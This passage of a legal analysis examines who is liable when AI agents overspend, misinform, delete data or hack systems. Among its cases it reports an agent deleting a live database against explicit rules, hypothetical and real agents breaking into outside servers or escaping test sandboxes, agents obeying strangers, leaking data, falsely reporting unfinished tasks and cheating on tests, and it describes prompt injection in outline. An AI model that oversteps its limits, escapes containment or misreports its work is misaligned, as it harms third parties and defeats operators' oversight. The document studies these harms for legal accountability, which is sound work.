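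Article 7 attributes an action as the parties have agreed. If they have agreed nothing, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. The guide lists facts that may help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action. Someone who sends a company's ready-made assistant to buy a printer may therefore be the buyer, even though the company runs the software. Attribution doesn't settle who pays in the end, and the buyer keeps any claim against the company.

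UNCITRAL's starting point is that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it produces. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes a limited exception. The other party can't rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The $150 printer order would probably fail both conditions. Agents sometimes overspend, and a seller would have no reason to be suspicious of a $150 order for a $150 printer. If a misplaced decimal point led the agent to offer $1,500, the seller should notice, and the operator would have a much better case. Sending the $100 limit with the order would meet the condition about the seller's knowledge, but the operator would still have to show that the overspending was unexpected. That may become harder as people learn how agents fail,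 because an operator who admits that agents often ignore budgets nearly admits that this one might. Still, general knowledge that agents make mistakes should not be enough to defeat the exception, since the guide calls for an objective judgement of the particular action in its circumstances and the exception would otherwise protect hardly anyone.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market rate shows why the exception matters. In April 2017 the exchange operator Quoine lost its outside price data through a lapse in upkeep. Its software then began buying the cryptocurrency ether at almost any price to close the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that used a backup price of ten bitcoin per ether when market data ran short. The program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the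 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, the rule that a contract can fail if one party is mistaken about an important term and the other knows it. Because nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, the majority of the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known that customers would trade under a mistake. In 2020 the court upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract. Damages were left to be assessed separately.

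One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked "what any reasonable trader would have thought" on learning of the trades, and he thought they obviously came from a serious error. IMDA quotes this passage and records the usual objection that traders would be less certain of their contracts if these depended on a judge's view of what is commercially reasonable.

The decision leaves open how to treat an agent that doesn't follow fixed rules. The majority's test could produce strange results for such an agent. Suppose a seller's agent notices that a buyer has misplaced a decimal point and accepts the offer before anyone corrects it. The seller's programmer never thought about such a case, so under the majority's test nobody knew of the mistake and the sale stands, although it wouldn't if a human salesperson had done the same. The agent's written reasoning might show what happened,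 but IMDA warns that such explanations don't reliably describe how a model reached its output.

Mance's test works better for these agents because it can be applied even when no person considered the particular trade. Article 8 of the Model Law similarly considers what the other party should have known. UNCITRAL's working group discussed adding a rule for determining the user's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

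### Moffatt v Air Canada

When an agent gives wrong information, the customer may not need to prove that the agent had authority. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

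The airline denied liability for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answer accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

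The tribunal based liability on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who relies on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract to give a discount. The difference could matter when a thoroughly tested agent still gives a wrong answer. The company might defend itself against a negligence claim by proving that it took care, but that would be no defence to a claim on a contract that its agent had apparent authority to make.

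The decision also gives little guidance on how courts would treat unpredictable software, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. The point most likely to last is that a company can't treat its own software as a separate party. California has since put a similar principle into law. According to FKKS, a statute in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

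### The German rulings

A court in Hamm had to address unpredictability more directly. In April 2025, a chatbot on a cosmetic medicine practice's website falsely told a user that the two doctors running the practice were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued. The practice replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its supplier had trained it only on correct material, and that nobody could trace the false answer to a human decision.

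The court ruled against the practice on 12 May 2026. It accepted that no person had decided on the individual answer, but found that the practice had chosen to use the chatbot and could influence how it answered. After the complaint, the practice had added an instruction and a keyword filter to stop the false claims, which helped prove it had enough control. The court ordered the practice to stop making such claims and to pay the association €260 in costs. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this ruling with the Canadian decision and suggests that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages.

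On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown above search results (LG München I, 2026). Someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview described the publisher as a scam that lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, though none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

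German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect participant in other people's wrongs, so it must act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the overview contained new statements generated by Google's system. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court said users' ability to check the links was irrelevant, since the summary made sense by itself and gave them no reason to doubt it. The court also did not consider AI summaries essential for using the internet, unlike ordinary search results.

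The publisher and a subsidiary won an order forbidding most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but no damages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public, and finds similar reasoning in rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. This overstates how settled the law is. The Munich decision is an interim order from a regional court, and the trade magazine Security Management reports that Google intends to appeal. The Hamm court also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so higher courts may still disagree.

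Still, the German decisions answer a question that Quoine left open, because both courts held a company responsible for words that no employee had written or foreseen. Both relied mainly on the company's control over the system. But under German law, an order to stop doing something is easier to obtain than compensation, which generally requires fault. The Munich court also left room for a rule under which the duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had already complained twice. That case concerned a false description of a publisher that was not Google's customer, so it leaves open whether an agent's promise creates a contract.

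### Should private limits bind outsiders?

Operators have a serious argument for letting private limits bind the people their agents deal with. Contracts rest on agreement, and an operator who wrote "no more than $100" did not agree to pay more. A seller who knows the buyer is an AI agent also knows it may make mistakes, and could ask for confirmation. The seller also loses little if the operator cancels before the printer ships.

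The main difficulty is that the seller can't see the instruction. To be safe, a seller would have to check with the operator before every sale, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Operators could also unfairly keep the good deals and escape the bad ones by producing a private limit. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, makes this point about companies that want to honour their chatbots' statements only when it suits them. An operator could even write the instruction after the purchase.

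The operator can also prevent the problem more easily. An operator who wants to spend no more than $100 can give the agent a payment card with a $100 limit. One who uses only a written instruction has chosen the weaker protection, so it seems fair for that operator to bear the $50.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company is bound by its AI agent as it would be by a human one. That is right for a business that uses an agent to sell to the public. A consumer has less control over a shopping assistant's software and may not be able to set a dependable spending cap. A right to cancel would protect consumers better than private limits on the agent's authority, which would move the loss from overspending to sellers who had done nothing wrong, because everyone knows about the right to cancel before the sale. Consumers in the European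 Union can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the buyer could cancel the printer order whatever authority the agent had.

Businesses can agree on cancellation rights in their contracts, but some have more bargaining power than others. IMDA's group worried that stronger parties might reserve a right to rescind any contract their agents make. A large retailer could then back out of its agent's promises while holding customers to theirs. Courts should be more suspicious of such a term when only one side has it.

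Not knowing the agent's instructions is a poor excuse for a seller when the order itself looks wrong. A seller who receives $1,500 for a $150 printer has reason to suspect a mistake without seeing those instructions, and so does a customer who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to sell a new car for a dollar. Neither should be able to enforce the deal.

### Publishing an agent's limits

If outsiders could read an agent's limits, the argument about hidden instructions would be much weaker. The printer agent could send each shop a signed message in a standard format, stating that its operator had authorised up to $100 including delivery. The shop's software would check the message before accepting the order. A shop that took $150 anyway could hardly say it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend that much.

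However, the limit must reach the other party at the right moment. Air Canada's correct policy was on its website, and the chatbot's answer linked to it, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Linking to its sources did not help Google either. A shop's software can check a limit in milliseconds, but a grieving passenger can't reasonably be expected to look for a technical file to find out whether a chatbot is allowed to discuss refunds. Publishing a limit should therefore count for much more when the other party is a program than when it is a human customer.

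The seller also needs to know that the limit is genuine. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that existing agent protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person and to legal terms that software would check each time the agent acts. This could make a stated limit much more dependable, but they list empirical validation as an open question. A simpler system might be enough for printers. It would need a signature from the operator or the operator's bank, an expiry date, and a way to prevent the agent from editing its own limit. MJ Rathbun, for example, could edit the file that defined its character.

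Some limits are hard to express in code. A program can compare $150 with $100, but it can't easily check whether a purchase meets the instruction "buy something reliable at a fair price". Even a clear limit can put the buyer at a disadvantage if the seller knows it, because a shop that knows the agent can spend $100 has little reason to offer a printer for $80. Operators may reasonably want to keep their maximum secret, as people do when they bargain for a house.

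Parties can define by contract what a published limit means. Article 7 of the Model Law already lets them agree how to attribute an automated action, either directly or by accepting a platform's rules. A marketplace could require agents to send a limit, and could declare any order above it invalid. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for trade between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved.

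A capped payment card is still one of the best ways to enforce a simple spending limit. The payment fails at $150, the seller never learns the maximum, and nobody has to argue about the agent's authority. Promises are harder to block, because a chatbot can offer a refund without moving any money. An airline that wants to limit such promises could have its chatbot show the official policy word for word and send requests for exceptions to a person.

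## Harm an agent causes outside its stated limits

Someone whose files an AI agent deletes, or whose server it breaks into, can't review the action beforehand, as a shop can review an agent's order before accepting it. They never relied on the agent's authority, so they can't use apparent authority to hold the operator liable, and they often have no contract with the operator. They will usually have to prove negligence, and the operator will usually reply that it had told the agent not to do it. The strength of that reply depends on what else the operator did.

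### Instructions and technical limits

An instruction is text that the model reads before acting, along with the task and anything else it has come across. It makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model may misread it or give more weight to finishing the task. A technical limit holds even if the model misreads or disregards it. If an agent's account has permission to read a database but not to delete from it, the database will reject the agent's delete command.

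In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company that mainly serves car-rental businesses, along with its backups. PocketOS kept both with the cloud company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the accident to 24 April. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent had instructions, but no technical limit prevented the deletion, which took nine seconds. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent had found an access token, which works much like a password, in an unrelated file. The token's permissions were broad enough to let the agent delete live data.

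The founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's written explanation. According to the summary in Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*, the agent wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked, and that it had broken explicit rules against destructive actions without approval. Such an explanation is poor evidence of why an agent acted, but it is better evidence that the rules existed.

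The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses had to reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway's explanation that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its API, the channel for automated commands, were immediate and permanent. Railway has since given the API the same delay, a technical limit that would have let PocketOS undo the damage however badly the agent behaved.

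Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed Cursor, the model and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that many people online blamed Crane. If a rental business had sued PocketOS, PocketOS could have pointed to the rules, but the claimant could fairly have replied that the agent couldn't have used the token if it had been unable to read it. The rules might also have hurt PocketOS's case, because an operator who writes "no destructive actions without approval" has clearly foreseen destructive actions. PocketOS's best argument would have been that it had no reason to know how much the token could do.

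An instruction can still be enough where the possible harm is small or easy to reverse, or where the operator has no means of setting permissions. It is less adequate as the possible harm grows and a technical limit becomes easier to impose. A careful operator would ask what the agent could do if it ignored every instruction, which is how the chat network Libera.Chat already judges bots.

Operators also need to check that their technical limits work. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and believed it was enforcing that limit. Because of a misconfiguration, the models did have access, and they got into the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed.

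### Alice and the cloud provider

The working group convened by IMDA applied the law of negligence to an invented case in which the user had been fairly careful. Alice uses a personal assistant from a company, Y, that operates a computer by reading the screen and clicking. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice lets the agent open a document that she stores with a cloud provider, Z. It contains her personal details and the number of a credit card with a payment limit. With every new task, she also tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase.

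Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and makes other customers' documents public. Thieves use the leaked data to steal some of those people's identities. In its written reasoning, the agent treats the break-in as something to ask Alice about, but she is asleep and the class might fill up, so it goes ahead.

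Alice's payment limit would have worked well against overspending, but her instruction was her only protection against a break-in. IMDA's group counted her as a user, but in practice she and Y share the operator's role, because she chose the task and Y decided most of what the agent could do.

Z and the people whose data leaked must first show that someone owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that each party could foresee its own carelessness causing damage. Singapore law also requires proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides, which is harder to show. Y has never dealt with the people whose documents leaked, and if it owes them a duty, it may owe one to everybody. Some members replied that whoever controls where and how an agent runs should have the agent's likely victims in mind. Z seems to have a stronger case than the other victims because Alice's agent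 was already using its service. Z may also have a contract with Alice, in which case it could avoid the argument about duty.

Y's disclaimer might narrow what it owes Alice. It is hard to see why it should affect strangers who never agreed to it.

The next element is breach. The group listed what each party controlled and then asked what reasonable care would have meant within that area.

| Party | What it controlled | Care it could have taken |
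|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, the model's built-in safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose where it still fails |
| Tool provider | The software that turns the model's choices into clicks and typing | Perhaps block sites it knows to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
| Y | The design of the assistant, its tools, its approval steps | Test whether the agent obeys users and avoids illegal acts; build in human oversight |
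| Alice | The task, her instructions, how closely she watched | Tell the agent to ask first, which she did; monitor it |
| Z | The security of its own servers | Take standard security measures, which it did; perhaps keep agents out |

The group's proposed standard for Alice, that of a "reasonable non-technical user", is favorable to her. The group doubted whether such a user must watch an agent constantly in case it does something strange. People delegate tasks like a midnight booking so that they don't have to stay up.

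Y is more exposed to liability. It could have learned from testing that the agent sometimes overrides a user's instruction to ask first, and made the software require approval for some actions. But a break-in through a browser can consist of the same clicks and typing as an ordinary booking, so no simple rule would catch every break-in. The group found it hard to say how many safeguards are reasonable, especially for a general-purpose product that appeals to users mainly because it can do almost anything. If Y had tested thoroughly and followed good industry practice, a court might find no breach.

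Even if there was a breach, Z and the others must show that it caused their loss. The agent's reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that the agent considered her instruction and overrode it, so better wording would probably have changed nothing. The same evidence may hurt Y, because it suggests that an approval step the agent couldn't skip might have prevented the break-in. However, such reasoning is not always reliable, and the group did not settle how much weight a court should give it. The behaviour may also have come from a combination of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's wording. Even if a claimant could prove that, dividing the damages would be complicated.

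The last obstacle is remoteness. The group thought Y could argue that hacking a cloud provider was "an abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for an assistant meant for daily errands. It also accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the story had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and the other victims would bear the loss themselves. This is one reason some members were attracted to strict liability, though others feared it would have no clear limit.

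### What has to be foreseeable

Foreseeability means different things at different stages of a negligence claim. To decide whether the defendant owed a duty, a court asks whether someone in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of harm to people like the claimant. To decide remoteness, it asks whether the type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, was foreseeable. How the harm came about generally doesn't matter.

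IMDA traces the rule about manner to *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. Post Office workers had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because anyone could expect a child to burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

On this reasoning, claimants need only show that their type of loss was foreseeable, not that anyone had imagined an agent hacking a server because its user was asleep. Much then depends on how they describe the loss. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. The people whose data leaked would describe their loss as financial loss from the misuse of personal data, a familiar danger for any assistant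 that handles such data, while Y would describe it as loss from an unprompted break-in at another company.

One sensible way to choose between these descriptions is to treat accidents as one type if the same precaution would guard against them all. Keeping an agent out of systems it has no permission to use guards against break-ins by any method, so the description can leave out the method. That precaution does little to stop the agent from booking the wrong class, so booking errors are better treated as a different type of harm.

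Some of IMDA's group argued more boldly that unpredictability is itself foreseeable, so whoever allows an agent more autonomy accepts more of the risk. Abungu also argues for holding developers liable. He traces an agent's opacity to "abstraction choices", in which developers give up some ability to understand and predict a system in return for better performance. He thinks they shouldn't then escape liability by saying that nobody could predict what it would do. He wants American courts to accept, as a general category, that autonomous agents can cause physical injury through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and whether the harm was too remote.

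Abungu limits this proposal to developers and personal injury. Part of the reasoning also applies to operators, since a business chooses how much an agent may do unattended and what it can access. It applies less well to Alice, who chose to use the agent but had no part in the design decisions that made it unpredictable.

If "something unexpected" counts as a type of harm, no loss is too remote, and negligence starts to look like strict liability. IMDA's group saw this problem and thought foreseeability would probably remain an issue unless someone defined the type of harm more narrowly.

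Particular failures become foreseeable as people learn about them, and this is a better basis for liability than a general warning that agents are unpredictable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave that way. IMDA's group was discussing Alice's case between March and May 2026, when an agent breaking into a company unasked could still seem like a freak event. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done this. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so the incident doesn't prove that a booking assistant will do the same, but a company selling one now has good reason to check.

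Published test results could also show what an operator should have known. Suppose a reputable public test found that one model cheated on 1% of its tasks and another on half of them. An operator couldn't assume the same rates in everyday use, and cheating on a task isn't the same as harming a stranger. But with a difference that large, choosing a model would become part of taking care. An operator who picked the worse model for unsupervised work when the better one was available would need to justify that choice. Even the better model would cheat about ten times a day if it ran a thousand tasks daily and cheated on 1% of them. An operator on that scale could predict that some tasks would go wrong, though not which ones.

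### Blaming the agent

California's AB 316 bars defendants, including operators, from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) takes a similar view, calling it a legal fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents with no principal behind them.

AB 316 leaves defendants their other defences, such as bringing evidence about causation and foreseeability or arguing that somebody else was partly at fault. If Alice's case arose in California, Y couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent decided on its own to hack Z. Y could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in, that its design made no difference, or that the model developer should pay a share. Alice could use the same defences, because the statute covers people who use AI as well as those who build it.

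A capable lawyer can often present the forbidden argument as a permitted one, by changing "the agent acted on its own" to "the agent's action was unforeseeable". AB 316 is still useful because the second argument depends on evidence. Y would have to discuss what it tested, what it knew and what others in the industry had seen, and the answers might be embarrassing. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, and the claimant must still prove every element of the claim.

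The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has taken a similar position without a new statute. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, criticised humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thought it was too early for new laws and wanted to enforce existing product liability and consumer protection laws.

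Ferguson's comparison works best for an agent that follows orders. PocketOS told its agent to work on a test system, but the agent deleted the live one. Nobody told Alice's assistant to hack anything. Calling such an agent a tool rightly draws attention to the people who chose and configured it, but a person can use a tool carefully and still have an accident. The FTC would have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, and Ferguson has taken a demanding view of unfairness. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and argued that the law required proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid.

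The FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Press reports at the end of September said it was looking at safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic ran those tests themselves, so the FTC can examine the two companies as operators without deciding what duties a developer has when a customer runs the agent.

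Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits were enforced. In a log of enforced limits, PocketOS's rule would look much weaker than a restricted token.

### Hacking law and human intent

Negligence leads at most to compensation, but a person who deliberately breaks into a computer can also go to prison. An agent can now do much the same thing without anyone intending it. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

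An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 made this a practical problem. The company was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards and was running them in an environment with one indirect link to the internet. The agents found a flaw in that link, got out and broke into Hugging Face. No customer had deployed them. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that roughly 700 of the about 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

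Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known those facts, but nobody has shown that a human at OpenAI asked the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a charge under the present wording.

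One provision punishes recklessly causing damage, but only when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and the damage results from that access. Cohen and colleagues point to this provision and say it is arguably reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. That recklessness could satisfy the damage requirement, but the access must still be intentional.

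The precedents they cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage he hadn't intended. He had, however, written the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed over a remote software update that the carmaker sent deliberately but that caused unintended damage. In both cases a human intended to access the affected computers, and that intent is missing when an agent enters a system nobody sent it to.

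Kajunju answers that the companies now know what their agents can do, so another break-in would be at least "knowing". This is a good argument for negligence, and perhaps for recklessness. It is less convincing as proof of intentional access, because a company can know that something may happen without intending it, as a haulage firm does with lorry accidents.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent may do what would make a person a criminal, and that current law may hold nobody responsible (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This seems largely right about criminal law, but civil law offers more. Ohm thought that negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices might all apply. However, part of the gap extends to civil claims, because the Computer Fraud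 and Abuse Act lets a victim sue only over a violation of the Act. AB 316 can't fill that gap, because it only removes a defence and the claimant must still prove intention.

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it asks for no damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Ohm would prefer clearer legislation to years of confusing case law. Members of Congress have drafted bills aimed mainly at developers.

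The intent rule also gives operators a reason to be vague. An operator who orders an agent to break into a rival's server has the necessary intention, but one who tells it to "find out their prices, whatever it takes" may get the same result and can say they never asked for a crime. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a rogue agent need not be malicious, since it may pursue its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. An operator who wants the agent to use those methods has little reason to forbid them.

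There is experimental evidence that people take advantage of this kind of vagueness. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine and only had to choose a goal for it, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12% to 16% were honest. Participants who had to give the machine explicit rules asked for less cheating than this group.

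The researchers also had people write instructions for language models and for human assistants. When the instructions were fully dishonest, the models were far more likely than the humans to carry them out. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The experiments involved only dice and small sums, far from corporate espionage, but the pattern is worrying because the participants who cheated most never had to tell the machine to lie. A court that looks only for an explicit order would miss people like them, and would do better to ask whether the operator chose a goal that obviously invited rule-breaking and left out a limit that any honest person would have included.

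### When an outsider manipulates the agent

In other cases, someone other than the operator intends the harm. An agent that reads emails and web pages can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, and attackers exploit this by hiding commands in what it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Sometimes an outsider can get an agent to cause harm just by asking openly.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Northeastern University, gave agents running on OpenClaw their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with them, sometimes trying to make them fail. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. In several cases they reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. The study is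 a collection of cases, so it shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

Hacking law works better when an outsider tricks an agent into opening a company's files than when the agent goes wrong unprompted, because a person intended the act and used the agent as the means. Unfortunately, such outsiders tend to be anonymous or abroad, so the victim will look for someone easier to sue.

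The operator will argue that a criminal caused the loss. Courts often accept that a stranger's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, but they make an exception when the defendant had a duty to guard against such an act. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and he had to pay for the jewellery a thief stole from the owner. An operator whose agent holds customers' data and takes orders from anyone who emails it is in a similar position towards those customers. Courts are more hesitant to impose liability when the victim has no relationship with the defendant, so a victim who isn't a customer would have the same difficulty establishing proximity as the people whose documents leaked in Alice's case.

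The care required is a little clearer here than in Alice's case, because the danger is more specific. An agent should take instructions only from people whose identity it has verified, much as Wikipedia requires of bots that edit on request. No single agent should have the combined ability to read strangers' messages, open confidential files and send data out without approval, since an attacker needs all three to steal data. An instruction to "ignore suspicious messages" is weak protection, because manipulation works by getting the model to disregard its instructions.

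These precautions are imperfect, so an operator who took them might still suffer an attack without having been careless. A careless operator can ask the court to assign part of the fault to the attacker, and AB 316 leaves that argument open. The attacker's share is worth little to the victim if nobody can find the attacker. Under California's general rules, an operator who shares the fault can still owe all of the victim's economic loss, such as stolen money, but only its own share of other losses, such as distress.

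## The duty to monitor, update and retire an agent

Precautions that are good enough when an operator starts an agent can stop working while the agent is still running. Access keys expire, attackers discover flaws in the software, and the company behind the model replaces it with a newer one. Maintenance means keeping the agent within its limits through such changes, and shutting it down when nobody intends to keep doing so.

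### What maintenance involves

Monitoring an agent means checking what it does, directly or through alerts, often enough to catch problems early. If nobody monitors it, mistakes accumulate until a stranger finds them, as Scott Shambaugh did with the agent MJ Rathbun.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an agent into other systems. They can cause trouble by expiring or by lasting too long. IMDA notes that Quoine's trading software stopped receiving outside prices because the company had failed to update its security credentials. The software kept trading anyway. At PocketOS, a powerful token still worked and was in a file where the agent could find it. An operator therefore has to cancel old credentials as well as renew current ones.

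Patching means installing corrections for known flaws in the agent's software and tools. Attackers can use a published correction to find the flaw it fixes, so a tool left unpatched becomes easier to attack. Operators also need to retest the agent after any change to its model, instructions or tools, because the earlier results are for a different version of the system.

Complaints matter because the people an agent affects are often the first to notice a fault. This is one reason Wikipedia requires bot operators to answer them. Elsewhere, an unanswered complaint is still good evidence that the operator knew about the problem and let it continue.

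To retire an agent, the operator should close the program, cancel the agent's credentials, remove its access to money, close or label its accounts, and keep its logs for as long as someone might bring a claim. If the operator only closes the program, the agent may start again when the computer restarts, or someone else may find a token that still works.

IMDA's working group listed failing to monitor or test an agent periodically among the errors that a business deploying one could make. It also recorded a possible argument for extending the duty to strangers. The argument is that companies should have strangers in mind because they intend people to use their products at scale and the public already expects them to fix security flaws. The group thought such a duty would need limits.

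### Knight Capital's forgotten code

A trading failure in 2012 shows how several of these lapses can combine, in software much simpler than an AI agent. Knight Capital, a large American broker, had a program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg would still stop.

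In late July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on the program's servers but missed one of the eight, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which sent out one order after another with no working count to stop it.

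In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because the old code then ran on those servers too.

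The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set this out in an October 2013 order. It was the agency's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last step before orders left the firm, and had not connected its overall capital limits to the account where the unwanted shares were building up. It also criticised Knight's procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

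Because the missing controls were themselves the violation, the SEC did not have to prove that Knight owed a particular victim a duty or that anyone could have foreseen this chain of events. Few operators of AI agents face a rule like that, so someone harmed by a badly maintained agent would usually have to prove negligence. Knight also had a strong financial reason to maintain its software, since it bore the trading loss itself, and still failed to do so. An operator whose agent mostly endangers other people's property has less reason to be careful.

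### The 2019 duties of care

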